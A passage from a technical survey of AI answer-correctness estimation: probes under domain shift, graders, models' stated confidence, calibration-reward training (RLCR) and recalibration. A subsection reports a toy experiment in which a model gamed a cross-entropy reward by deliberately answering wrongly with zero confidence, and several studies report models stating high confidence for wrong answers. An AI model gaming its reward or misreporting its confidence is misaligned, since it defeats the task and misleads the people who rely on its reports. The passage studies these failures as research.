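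For both models, a probe trained on several datasets from a different task did better than one trained on a single dataset from the same task, so the scores do not fall steadily from the second row of the table to the last. Variety in the training data may matter as much as similarity to the test data, which fits the good results from TriviaQA's mixed questions. Small differences in the table are unreliable, though, because each figure comes from one training run. In a check with five runs, the standard deviation for probes trained on a different task was 0.05, averaged over three datasets.

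To see why the probes failed, the researchers compressed Llama's hidden states into two dimensions and plotted right and wrong answers. The two groups were partly separate when the compression was fitted to the test dataset, but mostly overlapped when it was fitted to a different task. Linear probes trained on each dataset separately still worked, so the hidden states contained information about correctness but encoded it differently in different tasks, much as they seem to between trivia and word problems.

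Token probability stays steady on short answers, so one simple remedy is to rely on it more as answers move further from the probe's training data. Stacey and colleagues call this hybrid back-off. They measure how far a new answer's hidden state lies from those in the training data. Answers closest to the training data get an equal mix of the probe's score and token probability. The probe's share shrinks with distance, and beyond the median distance of the training examples, the method uses only token probability. For Llama, it had a PRR of 0.66 on the training dataset, 0.61 under the mildest shift and 0.57 under the other three, where it used token probability alone. The method combines ranks instead of raw scores, so a live system would need a stored set of answers to rank each new one against.

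### Long answers and the choice of grader

Hybrid back-off cannot help with long answers, because token probability was no better than chance on them. The probes fell to between 0.03 and 0.12 under every shift. But this result depends heavily on how the researchers graded the answers.

Their main grader was AlignScore, a small language model that estimates how well a reference text supports an answer. The same Llama probes scored higher when evaluated against the verdicts of a large language model acting as judge. On long answers, PRR under shift rose to between 0.08 and 0.14. On PubMedQA, the score under the mildest shift rose from 0.04 to 0.32. On short answers, PRR rose from 0.35 to 0.48 for the probe trained on several datasets from a different task.

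The two graders also seem to rank long answers differently. A probe trained on PubMedQA with the judge's labels scored −0.08 on the same dataset when AlignScore did the grading, so it failed even without a change of domain. One of the researchers compared by hand 50 pairs of summaries from XSum, one of the news datasets. On a scale where 1 is full agreement with the human preference and 0 is none, the judge scored 0.52 and AlignScore 0.32. Neither figure is high, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The near-chance scores on long answers therefore partly reflect poor grading, which makes them weaker evidence that probes fail there.

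Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that the choice of grader matters for short answers as well. On SciQ, a language-model judge agreed with a human on 94% of the answers they checked. AlignScore, with its scores split at 0.5 into right and wrong, agreed with the human on 60%, and a common measure of word overlap on 55%. Probes trained on the judge's labels also had the highest AUROC.

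Labeling each claim in a long answer separately avoids giving one label to a mix of correct and incorrect claims. Srey and colleagues had three models write passages about 500 people, places, works and events, then used a language model to extract single factual claims and another to label them. On these claims, they tested probes trained on about 7,000 short benchmark answers, with no long passages, and probes trained on 256 claims from biographies.

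For Qwen3-8B, a probe of the last hidden state trained on biography claims had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set of biographies, but averaged 0.62 over eight other sets of passages. The entropy of the model's token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are and requires no training, averaged 0.68 on those eight sets. Probes trained on short answers were among the best methods for Qwen, but for Gemma and Llama, scores that required no training were often as good or better. Some probes were close to chance in some subjects. Training on short answers can therefore give a deployer a starting point for long text, but the resulting probe may not be reliable in every subject.

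The researchers also passed the claims through an open model other than the one that wrote the text, and probed that open model's hidden states. The results were often competitive, so a deployer could try this with a closed model's output.

### Signals and probe designs that transfer

The choice of input matters a lot on new domains, even when it matters little on the training domain. Srey and colleagues compared 19 inputs on seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The table shows average AUROC for Qwen3-8B when the probe was trained on a different dataset.

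| Input to the probe | Same answer format | Different answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt compared with the reply | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden states averaged over layers and tokens | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last hidden state | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Token probability | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The lookback ratio, the attention input, was the best choice for a new dataset with the same format, but for a new format it ranked around the middle of the 19 inputs and was barely better than chance. The score for internal variance hardly dropped when the format changed. This input consists of two measures of how much the layers' hidden states differ from each other, plus the entropy of the token probabilities. A probe that uses only three numbers can't easily memorize the peculiarities of a format, which probably explains both its lower score on a familiar format and its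 stability on a new one.

This evidence alone is not enough reason to adopt internal variance. Compact inputs like this one generally held up better for Gemma-3-12B too, but the ranking of individual inputs changed substantially. Measures that reduce the differences between layers to a single number were also unstable. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders, because high values went with right answers in one training set and wrong answers in another.

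One way to avoid learning the wrong direction is to fix it in advance. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, used the spread of the model's attention. Each attention head, a component that gathers information from other tokens, divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can see. If the weights are p₁, p₂ and so on, the spread is:

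$$s = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

The spread is 0 when all the attention weight is on one token and 0.9 when ten tokens share it equally. The researchers argue that further training would still change widely spread attention, so an answer that relies on it is less likely to rest on something the model has learned well. They therefore predicted that more spread means a higher chance of error, and took a plain average of the spread over all heads.

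They also trained logistic-regression probes on attention spread and other inputs, using five models and five datasets. The probes on attention spread and on hidden states both averaged an AUROC of 0.87 in the domains they were trained on. In other domains, AUROC fell by 0.131 for the attention-spread probe, 0.176 for the lookback-ratio probe, 0.274 for the probe on a measure of how information moves between layers, and 0.299 for the hidden-state probe. The untrained average of attention spread scored 0.736, within 0.001 of the transferred probe that used the same input, so training that probe gave no advantage in new domains.

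The figure for hidden states should be treated with caution. Ostmeier and colleagues report the transferred probe's AUROC as 0.739 in one place and about 0.62 in another, so it is unclear how far AUROC fell in the new domain. They also took hidden states from the final layer, which Stacey and colleagues found to be a poor choice. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, the final layer's PRR was 0.52 on the training dataset and −0.05 on a new task, compared with 0.58 and 0.25 for the middle layer.

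The choice of tokens the probe reads also matters more on new tasks than on the training dataset. With the middle layer, averaging over all the answer's tokens gave a PRR of 0.58 on the training dataset, and using only the answer's last token gave 0.57. On a new task, these fell to 0.25 and 0.09. Using the last token before the answer, which a probe must do to predict correctness in advance, gave 0.46 on the training dataset and 0.07 on the new task. Someone who compared these options only on questions like the training data would have seen little reason to prefer one layer or to average over the answer.

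The studies disagree about whether linear probes transfer better than larger ones. Srey and colleagues found that larger networks generally transferred worse than linear probes. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be substantially less robust than small neural networks, depending on the training method. Neither result is much reason to expect a more elaborate probe to solve the problem of poor transfer.

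### New languages

Probes often still work in languages they were not trained on. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on French answers and tested it on five other languages without retraining. They used two datasets with the same questions in every language, so subject, task and answer format stayed nearly constant. The probe used a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers at the answer's last token. The table shows its results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of factual questions, and on the Global-MMLU questions that make sense without answer options.

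| Language | MKQA: AUROC | MKQA: calibration error | Global-MMLU: AUROC | Global-MMLU: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

On Global-MMLU, the French probe's AUROC was within 0.08 of that of a probe trained on the target language in every case. On MKQA, it was within 0.01 for Spanish and Russian but 0.23 lower for Japanese. Removing the middle layers from the weighted average hurt performance the most. Earlier studies have found that models represent different languages most similarly in those layers, which would explain why a probe trained on one language can work on another.

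Across all pairs of languages, ranking generally got worse with linguistic distance, whereas calibration depended more on how much the answering model's accuracy differed between the two languages. This makes sense, because a probe trained on data with a certain share of correct answers will be miscalibrated when that share changes. But the difference in accuracy cannot fully explain the calibration error. Qwen's accuracy on Global-MMLU was only five percentage points lower in Russian (22%) than in French (27%), yet the calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.42, so the probe must also have given the Russian answers much higher scores.

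Token probability again ranked answers about equally well across languages. On MKQA, its average over the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.81 for Spanish, 0.79 for Russian and 0.81 for Japanese. The probe's AUROC for Japanese was only 0.64. Token probability's calibration error in these languages was between 0.56 and 0.62, far worse than the probe's. Kyriakou and colleagues did not recalibrate either signal. A deployer with a few hundred graded answers in Japanese could probably correct token probability's calibration by rescaling it, but rescaling would not improve the probe's ranking.

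### Why the studies seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study means by a new domain. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that no two papers had used the same combination of out-of-domain datasets, and that 54% had tested only one type of shift. A probe can succeed when moved from trivia to birth years, where the model still recalls one fact in a few words, but fail when moved from summaries to trivia, where almost everything about the answer changes. Even the five degrees of shift in ProbeDrift mix changes of subject, length and difficulty, so they cannot show which of these makes probes perform worse.

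The same result can look like a success or a failure depending on the baseline. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with weak baselines and found that it clearly outperformed them. Stacey and colleagues compared theirs with token probability and found that it usually did worse, even though its PRR of 0.35 was well above chance. These findings are compatible because the baselines differed. In the survey, 46% of papers left out a strong untrained baseline.

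However, token probability is a weaker signal in some settings. Srey and colleagues found it close to chance when they averaged the highest probability at each token and trained a probe on the result. Their prompts for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions required replies such as "Answer: B". The word "Answer" is nearly certain whatever the model chooses, so its probability may have masked that of the token that gave the model's choice. How well untrained signals work also varies between models. In Ostmeier and colleagues' tests, attention spread had an average AUROC above 0.8 on two of the three Qwen3 models and 0.80 on the third, but only 0.54 on Llama-3.1-8B. The entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.72 on Llama and no more than 0.63 on the Qwen models.

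In a short factual answer, most of the uncertainty concerns the fact itself, so the probability of the words is a good guide to whether the answer is correct. A summary can be worded correctly in many ways, so a low probability may mean only that the wording is unusual. Word probability, which needs no training, is therefore a weak baseline for a probe on long answers, but the probe's labels are also less reliable there. Results on long answers will remain hard to compare until studies use graders that agree with people about which answers are right.

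The tests on cities, notable people and medals do not compare the probe with token probability. That comparison is easy to run for short answers, and it would show whether the probe keeps its lead when a deployer can wait for the model to answer.

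## The model's own stated confidence as the rival signal

Instead of building a calibrator, a deployer can prompt the model to state its confidence, which requires no graded answers. A calibrator is worth building only if it predicts correctness better than the model's stated confidence does.

### Asking for a number

Some prompts ask for an answer and a confidence score in the same reply. Others use a two-step form, in which the model answers and a second prompt then shows it the question and its answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, used the two-step form and asked for a whole number from 0 to 99. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offered ten phrases instead, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a range of ten percentage points. A prompt can also ask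 for confidence before the model attempts the problem, and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence stated before and after solving.

A program then has to find the number in the reply, and it can fail to do so. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models with several versions of each prompt. With one wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence score in fewer than 5% of its replies on three of five datasets, but with most other wordings it did so at least 80% of the time. Unreadable replies are left out of the calibration score, so a good calibration score may describe only some of the answers.

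The stated confidences that Karmakar and Chatterjee could parse were far too high on hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, the five models answered between 16% and 29% correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Token probability was also too high, but by much less. On easier tasks, neither signal was consistently better calibrated. A model that nearly always states high confidence will look well calibrated on tasks it usually gets right.

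### Why the number is often uninformative

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tests the version of Apple's on-device language model that is available to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. On factual questions, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8 out of 100, but that confidence predicted whether its answers were correct no better than guessing (AUROC 0.47). Three open models of similar size had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

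The model's calibration error was 0.70. When confidence barely varies, this error is roughly the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which implies that the model was right about 29% of the time. The researchers graded answers by exact match, so they may have marked some correct answers wrong for being worded differently, which would inflate the calibration error.

Agreement among the same model's answers predicted its errors better than its stated confidence did. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each question and measured how well they agreed. This measure had an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.79 on grade-school mathematics, compared with 0.53 and 0.52 for stated confidence.

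Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause inside two models with 3 billion parameters. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer in the conversation with a different one, asked for its confidence, and measured how strongly it favored high numbers over low ones. In one example, the model had said that Henry Feilden was an architect. The replacements were "politician" (correct), "political leader" (similar in meaning), "priest" (plausible but wrong), and "board game".

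All four kinds of replacement lowered the preference for high numbers by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 on the researchers' scale, and true replacements had about the same effect as false ones. The inflated confidence therefore seems tied to the answer the model has committed to, whether or not that answer is true.

This result covers only part of what affects stated confidence, because Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which inserting the true answer made confidence fall sharply. In other cases, inserting it made confidence rise, and different parts of the model were responsible.

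The study also tested whether adjusting ten components of the model while it produced its confidence score would correct the inflation. For Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.65 to 0.07. However, Platt scaling, an ordinary recalibration method, can do as well. For Llama-3.2-3B on the same questions, it reduced the error to 0.008, compared with 0.018 for the best adjustment. The study measured calibration error and Brier score but not AUROC, so it does not show whether the adjusted scores were any better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

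Larger models can state more useful confidence scores without special training. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.76 and 0.20 for token probability.

The researchers concluded that the model's stated confidence reflects only part of a richer internal signal. They showed the model its own answers and asked whether each was correct. A probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted the model's yes or no with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of stated confidence, token probability and actual correctness.

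That probe predicts the model's verdict, which is often wrong. The model endorsed 98% of its correct answers but rejected only 32% of its incorrect ones. Even a probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would therefore have an AUROC of only (0.98 + 0.32)/2 = 0.65 for correctness, which is lower than the AUROC of the model's stated confidence.

### Frontier models

Some frontier models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) reports accuracy, calibration error and Brier score for a range of commercial models. The last column of the table, calculated here from the accuracy column, gives the Brier score of a predictor that always outputs the model's overall accuracy.

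| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

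The top three models clearly beat the constant prediction, so their stated confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. It may do so partly by reflecting how hard a question is for models in general. Moran and Whiting found that the confidence of 20 models mostly reflected this shared difficulty. The bottom three do no better than the constant prediction, and Flash-Lite does far worse. Flash-Lite belongs to the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a recent release date does not guarantee useful confidence.

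Newer models also differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested models as agents that answer questions from evidence. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Those answers had an average stated confidence of 98.5, but only 83% were right. Because the scores vary so little, they would give a deployer little help in choosing which doubtful answers to send to a reviewer. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely and was close to calibrated, though it became mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the relevant evidence.

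A related model gave more useful predictions on a much harder task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave each one a probability of success, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714. The selection had already excluded conjectures that the model rated as hopeless, which probably made the rest harder to rank.

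### Rewarding honest confidence

Standard training does not reward a reasoning model for stating its confidence honestly. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

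$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier penalty for a single answer. Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The average reward is then:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.91 when it is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, an average of 0.49. Stating 1 earns 1 or −1, an average of 0.40, and stating 0.5 earns an average of 0.45.

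The reward must also encourage the model to give its best answer. If the model's stated confidence matches p, the answer's chance of being correct, the average reward is p². That is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct and 0.04 for one with a 20% chance. The model could avoid any penalty by giving a clearly wrong answer with a confidence of 0, but it would then earn 0, which is never more than the average reward for an honest attempt.

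Some penalties that encourage honest probabilities can still make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. If cross-entropy replaces the Brier penalty, a right answer given with confidence q earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). Honest confidence is still best for any given answer. But an answer with a 20% chance of being right then earns −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

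A larger bonus for right answers would reduce this problem but never remove it. If the bonus is λ and confidence is honest, the average reward W changes with p at these rates:

$$W'_{\text{Brier}}(p) = \lambda - (1 - 2p), \qquad W'_{\text{log}}(p) = \lambda - \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The Brier penalty is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough to ensure that a better answer always earns a higher reward. The cross-entropy penalty grows without limit as p approaches 0, so however large the bonus, slightly improving an answer that is unlikely enough to be right lowers the reward.

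Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task where a model saw at most five draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer. With the cross-entropy reward, the model learned to give the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier reward, it made real predictions and was right 34% of the time. On ordinary factual questions, the cross-entropy version did not collapse and was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier version.

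### RLCR compared with trained calibrators

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Damani and colleagues had removed some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer most of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained one copy of the model with RLCR and another with the usual right-or-wrong reward. They then trained three calibrators on the second copy's answers: a linear probe on its final layer and two answer readers fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, one to minimize cross-entropy and the other to minimize the Brier score.

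The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and two levels of mathematics. None of the methods was trained on those six.

| Confidence signal | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, usual reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
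| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Answer reader, cross-entropy | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Answer reader, Brier | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR's lead over the answer readers was within the margin of error, and token probability ranked answers at least as well. On the other datasets, RLCR's AUROC barely fell, while those of the answer readers dropped to 0.58 and 0.60. RLCR was also slightly more accurate there, at 56.2% compared with 53.9%, so its scores apply to a somewhat different set of answers than the calibrators' scores do.

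RLCR's advantage in ranking was more consistent than its advantage in calibration. Its AUROC was higher than the cross-entropy answer reader's on all six datasets, while its calibration error was lower on three, equal on one and higher on two. On GSM8K, for example, RLCR's calibration error was 0.20 and the answer reader's was 0.07. On SimpleQA, the set of obscure facts, RLCR's was 0.34 and the Brier answer reader's was 0.06. The ranking advantage is also more valuable, because recalibration cannot improve ranking.

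The result was less favorable to RLCR after training on mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for both answer readers. RLCR caught up when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of detailed error analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. But this version was 43.8% accurate on other subjects, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt restored most of the lost accuracy.

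Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers better. The model reasons about its uncertainty before stating a number. It has to keep adjusting its confidence during training as its answers improve, which may make the skill more robust. And because one model both answers and judges, the judgment can draw on the representations that produced the answer.

"Beyond Binary Rewards" directly tested how much the written analysis improves calibration. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets. The model trained with the usual reward still had errors of 0.34 and 0.39 when prompted to write an analysis. The analysis helps, but most of the improvement comes from the RLCR reward.

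This comparison did not use the strongest available calibrators. The probe used the final layer, which Stacey and colleagues found much worse than the middle layer on new tasks. The calibrators that read the answer were trained on one model's answers to one dataset. On TriviaQA, which was new to them, the cross-entropy version had an AUROC of 0.57. The generalized calibrator of Xiao and colleagues, also new to TriviaQA but trained on more varied answers, reached about 0.90. The two were tested on answers from different models, but training on similarly varied answers might have closed much of the gap with RLCR.

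The researchers also trained OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B with RLCR and again found better confidence estimates than with the usual reward. They did not compare those models with calibrators or test larger models.

### A forecasting probe with the opposite result

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) reports a case in which a probe stayed better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. Its prompt explained the Brier score and instructed it to maximize its reward under that rule. The model was still overconfident. Forecasts with an average stated confidence of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those with an average of 0.75 came true 44% of the time.

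The probe read the hidden states at layer 21 of 36 over the prompt and reasoning, and combined them using measures of how different directions varied together. On questions like those in its training data, the probe and stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the probe had a lower calibration error (0.044 versus 0.093).

The researchers then tested both methods on questions from two news sources that were not in the training data. On Sky Sports questions, calibration error was 0.064 for the probe and 0.089 for stated confidence. On Al Jazeera questions, it was 0.140 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence. Stated confidence ranked the Al Jazeera forecasts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.587, but the researchers don't report the probe's AUROC on those questions. The probe's advantage on new sources is therefore shown only for calibration, and it is small enough that recalibrating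 the stated confidence might remove it.

The shift was also milder than in the RLCR experiment. The topics and part of the prompt format changed, but the model was still forecasting news events, whereas RLCR went from questions about supplied paragraphs to mathematics. The probe had better conditions too, because it used a middle layer and trained on about 50,000 questions.

A second experiment by Sarfati and colleagues comes closer to directly comparing a good probe with trained confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, a method that rewards reasoning and stated confidence separately. They then trained a probe on the model's attempts at about 4,000 MATH problems and tested the probe and the stated confidence on harder competition problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.929. The best alternative was token probability at 0.865, so stated confidence scored no higher than that. But recalibrated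 stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143).

### Training a model to report a probe's reading

If a probe can extract better confidence estimates than the model states, a developer could train the model to state the probe's estimates instead. Users would then get them through an ordinary text interface. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) develops this idea for reasoning models by training a calibrated probe, replacing the model's written confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuning the original model on the edited responses. Because the training target is the probe's estimate, the model may also learn the probe's mistakes.

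Such training can go wrong, as it did in an experiment with a different target. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to TriviaQA questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes on its hidden states scored between 0.62 and 0.84. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% when none were to 95% when all were.

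Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was correct. This filter was meant to avoid teaching the model wrong answers, but it also removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The fine-tuned model learned to state high confidence almost every time. Its AUROC fell to 0.509, and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

After seeing this failure, Cacioli tried again with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions and from 0.535 to 0.616 on MMLU, which was not in the training data. A control with shuffled targets stayed at chance on trivia, so the model had learned more than how to format its replies.

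Even this version was a poor substitute for a probe. It stated only two confidence values, 5% and 95%, and the answers it gave with them were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. Its AUROC on trivia was below the 0.84 of the best probe on the original model, and the loss of accuracy remained. Low-confidence examples are clearly necessary, but a model that learns them from its own wrong answers may also learn to repeat those answers.

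Damani and colleagues tried to preserve accuracy by taking a model that had already learned to answer and training only its analysis and confidence. The model remained accurate, but its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.57 on the other datasets. RLCR, which trains answers and confidence together, reached 0.69 and 0.68.

### Direct comparisons in new domains

Few studies have tested stated confidence and a calibrator under the same change of domain. ProbeDrift used token probability, not stated confidence, as its baseline, and the comparison with stated confidence in *Pinocchio* used the same benchmarks for training and testing. The table lists the studies that have tested both under the same change. Where a study trained two answer readers, the table gives the better result for each measure.

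In these studies, stated confidence beat calibrators in both ranking and calibration only when the model had RLCR training and the calibrators were trained on a narrow set of questions. A probe ranked answers better than untrained stated confidence on new factual subjects, and better than DCPO-trained confidence on harder mathematics. The largest answering model had 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear from the table whether a calibrator would beat the stated confidence of the best frontier models in a new domain.

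| Study | Signals compared | Change of domain | Better ranking (AUROC) | Better calibration (calibration error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Untrained stated confidence; probe | Trivia to three narrower factual subjects | Probe: 0.66–0.84, against 0.55–0.63 | Not compared |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Untrained stated confidence; probe | Trivia to grade-school word problems | Neither: probe 0.56, stated confidence 0.54 | Not compared |
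| Damani and colleagues | RLCR stated confidence; answer readers; final-layer probe | HotpotQA to six other datasets | RLCR: 0.68, against 0.60 and 0.53 | RLCR: 0.21, against 0.24 and 0.38 |
| Damani and colleagues | RLCR stated confidence; answer readers; final-layer probe | Mathematics to five other datasets | RLCR: 0.60, against 0.57 and 0.53 | RLCR: 0.25, against 0.27 and 0.30 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Forecaster's stated confidence; middle-layer probe | News forecasts to two new sources | Not compared | Probe: 0.064 and 0.140, against 0.089 and 0.178 |
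| Sarfati and colleagues | DCPO-trained stated confidence; middle-layer probe | MATH to harder competition problems | Probe: 0.929, against at most 0.865 | Recalibrated stated confidence: 0.125, against 0.143 |

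## Turning a score into a probability and a decision

A deployer needs to turn a calibrator's score into a decision, such as whether to release an answer or send it to a reviewer. The deployer usually first recalibrates the scores on graded answers to its own users' questions, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, and then picks a cut-off based on the harm from wrong answers and the expense of reviews.

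### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling passes each score s through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s + \beta)}}$$

The deployer picks the α and β that minimize cross-entropy on the graded answers. Changing β moves every probability up or down, and changing α spreads them out or draws them together. The method assumes that the log-odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a linear function of the score. A few dozen labels can give a rough estimate of α and β, but if the true relationship isn't linear, more labels will not remove the resulting error.

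Platt scaling can distort scores that were already accurate if s is the calibrator's probability rather than its log-odds. With log-odds, setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, but no α and β can do this when s is a probability. This may explain what happened when Xiao and colleagues recalibrated a generalized calibrator that was already accurate on TriviaQA. Platt scaling raised its calibration error by an average of 0.013 across eight answering models, while temperature scaling, which adjusts only the slope of the log-odds, lowered it by 0.003.

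Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It finds the non-decreasing function g that fits the outcomes most closely:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{i}\bigl(y_i - g(s_i)\bigr)^2 \quad \text{with } g(s_i) \le g(s_j) \text{ whenever } s_i \le s_j$$

To find g, a program sorts the answers by score and averages neighbours whose outcomes are in the wrong order, until none are out of order. Suppose five answers have scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so both get their average, 0.5, and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method gives a probability of 1 based on only two answers, which shows how easily it overfits a small sample. Hayes and colleagues limited its output to between 0.01 and 0.99.

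### Why recalibration cannot repair a ranking

Platt scaling with a positive α preserves the order of the scores, because αs + β rises with the score s and the sigmoid rises with αs + β. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the best fit has α near zero and gives every answer a probability close to the average accuracy. Those probabilities are well calibrated but don't help in choosing between answers. A negative α reverses the order, which is a warning that the calibrator has failed in the new domain.

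Isotonic regression never reverses two scores either, but it creates ties. In the example above, the right answer at 0.5 ranked below the wrong one at 0.6. A tied pair counts as half, so tying them raises AUROC from 5/6 to 5.5/6. Such ties can explain how isotonic regression slightly raised the AUROC of stated confidence in *Pinocchio*. Ties can also remove useful distinctions. When Hayes and colleagues recalibrated their own calibrator for three answering models, isotonic regression lowered the calibrator's average AUROC from 0.874 to 0.866.

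Hayes and colleagues also excluded whole domains from training, a harder test than excluding single benchmarks. Platt scaling with about 100 labels from the excluded domain cut the pooled calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050. The calibrator also ranked answers less well in excluded domains, and recalibration did not fix this.

### When only the accuracy changes

Sometimes the answering model is right less often on the new questions. If nothing else has changed, the deployer can correct the probabilities without fitting a curve.

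Suppose the calibrator's training data had 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones. It gave a score of 0.80 to 60% of the right answers (420) and 35% of the wrong ones (105), so 420 of the 525 answers with that score were right, which is 80%. In a new domain, only 400 of 1,000 answers are right. If the same shares still get this score, 240 right answers and 210 wrong ones will have it, and the probability that an answer with this score is right falls to 240/450, or about 0.53.

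The same calculation works for any score. If π is the old accuracy and π′ the new one, the corrected probability p′ satisfies:

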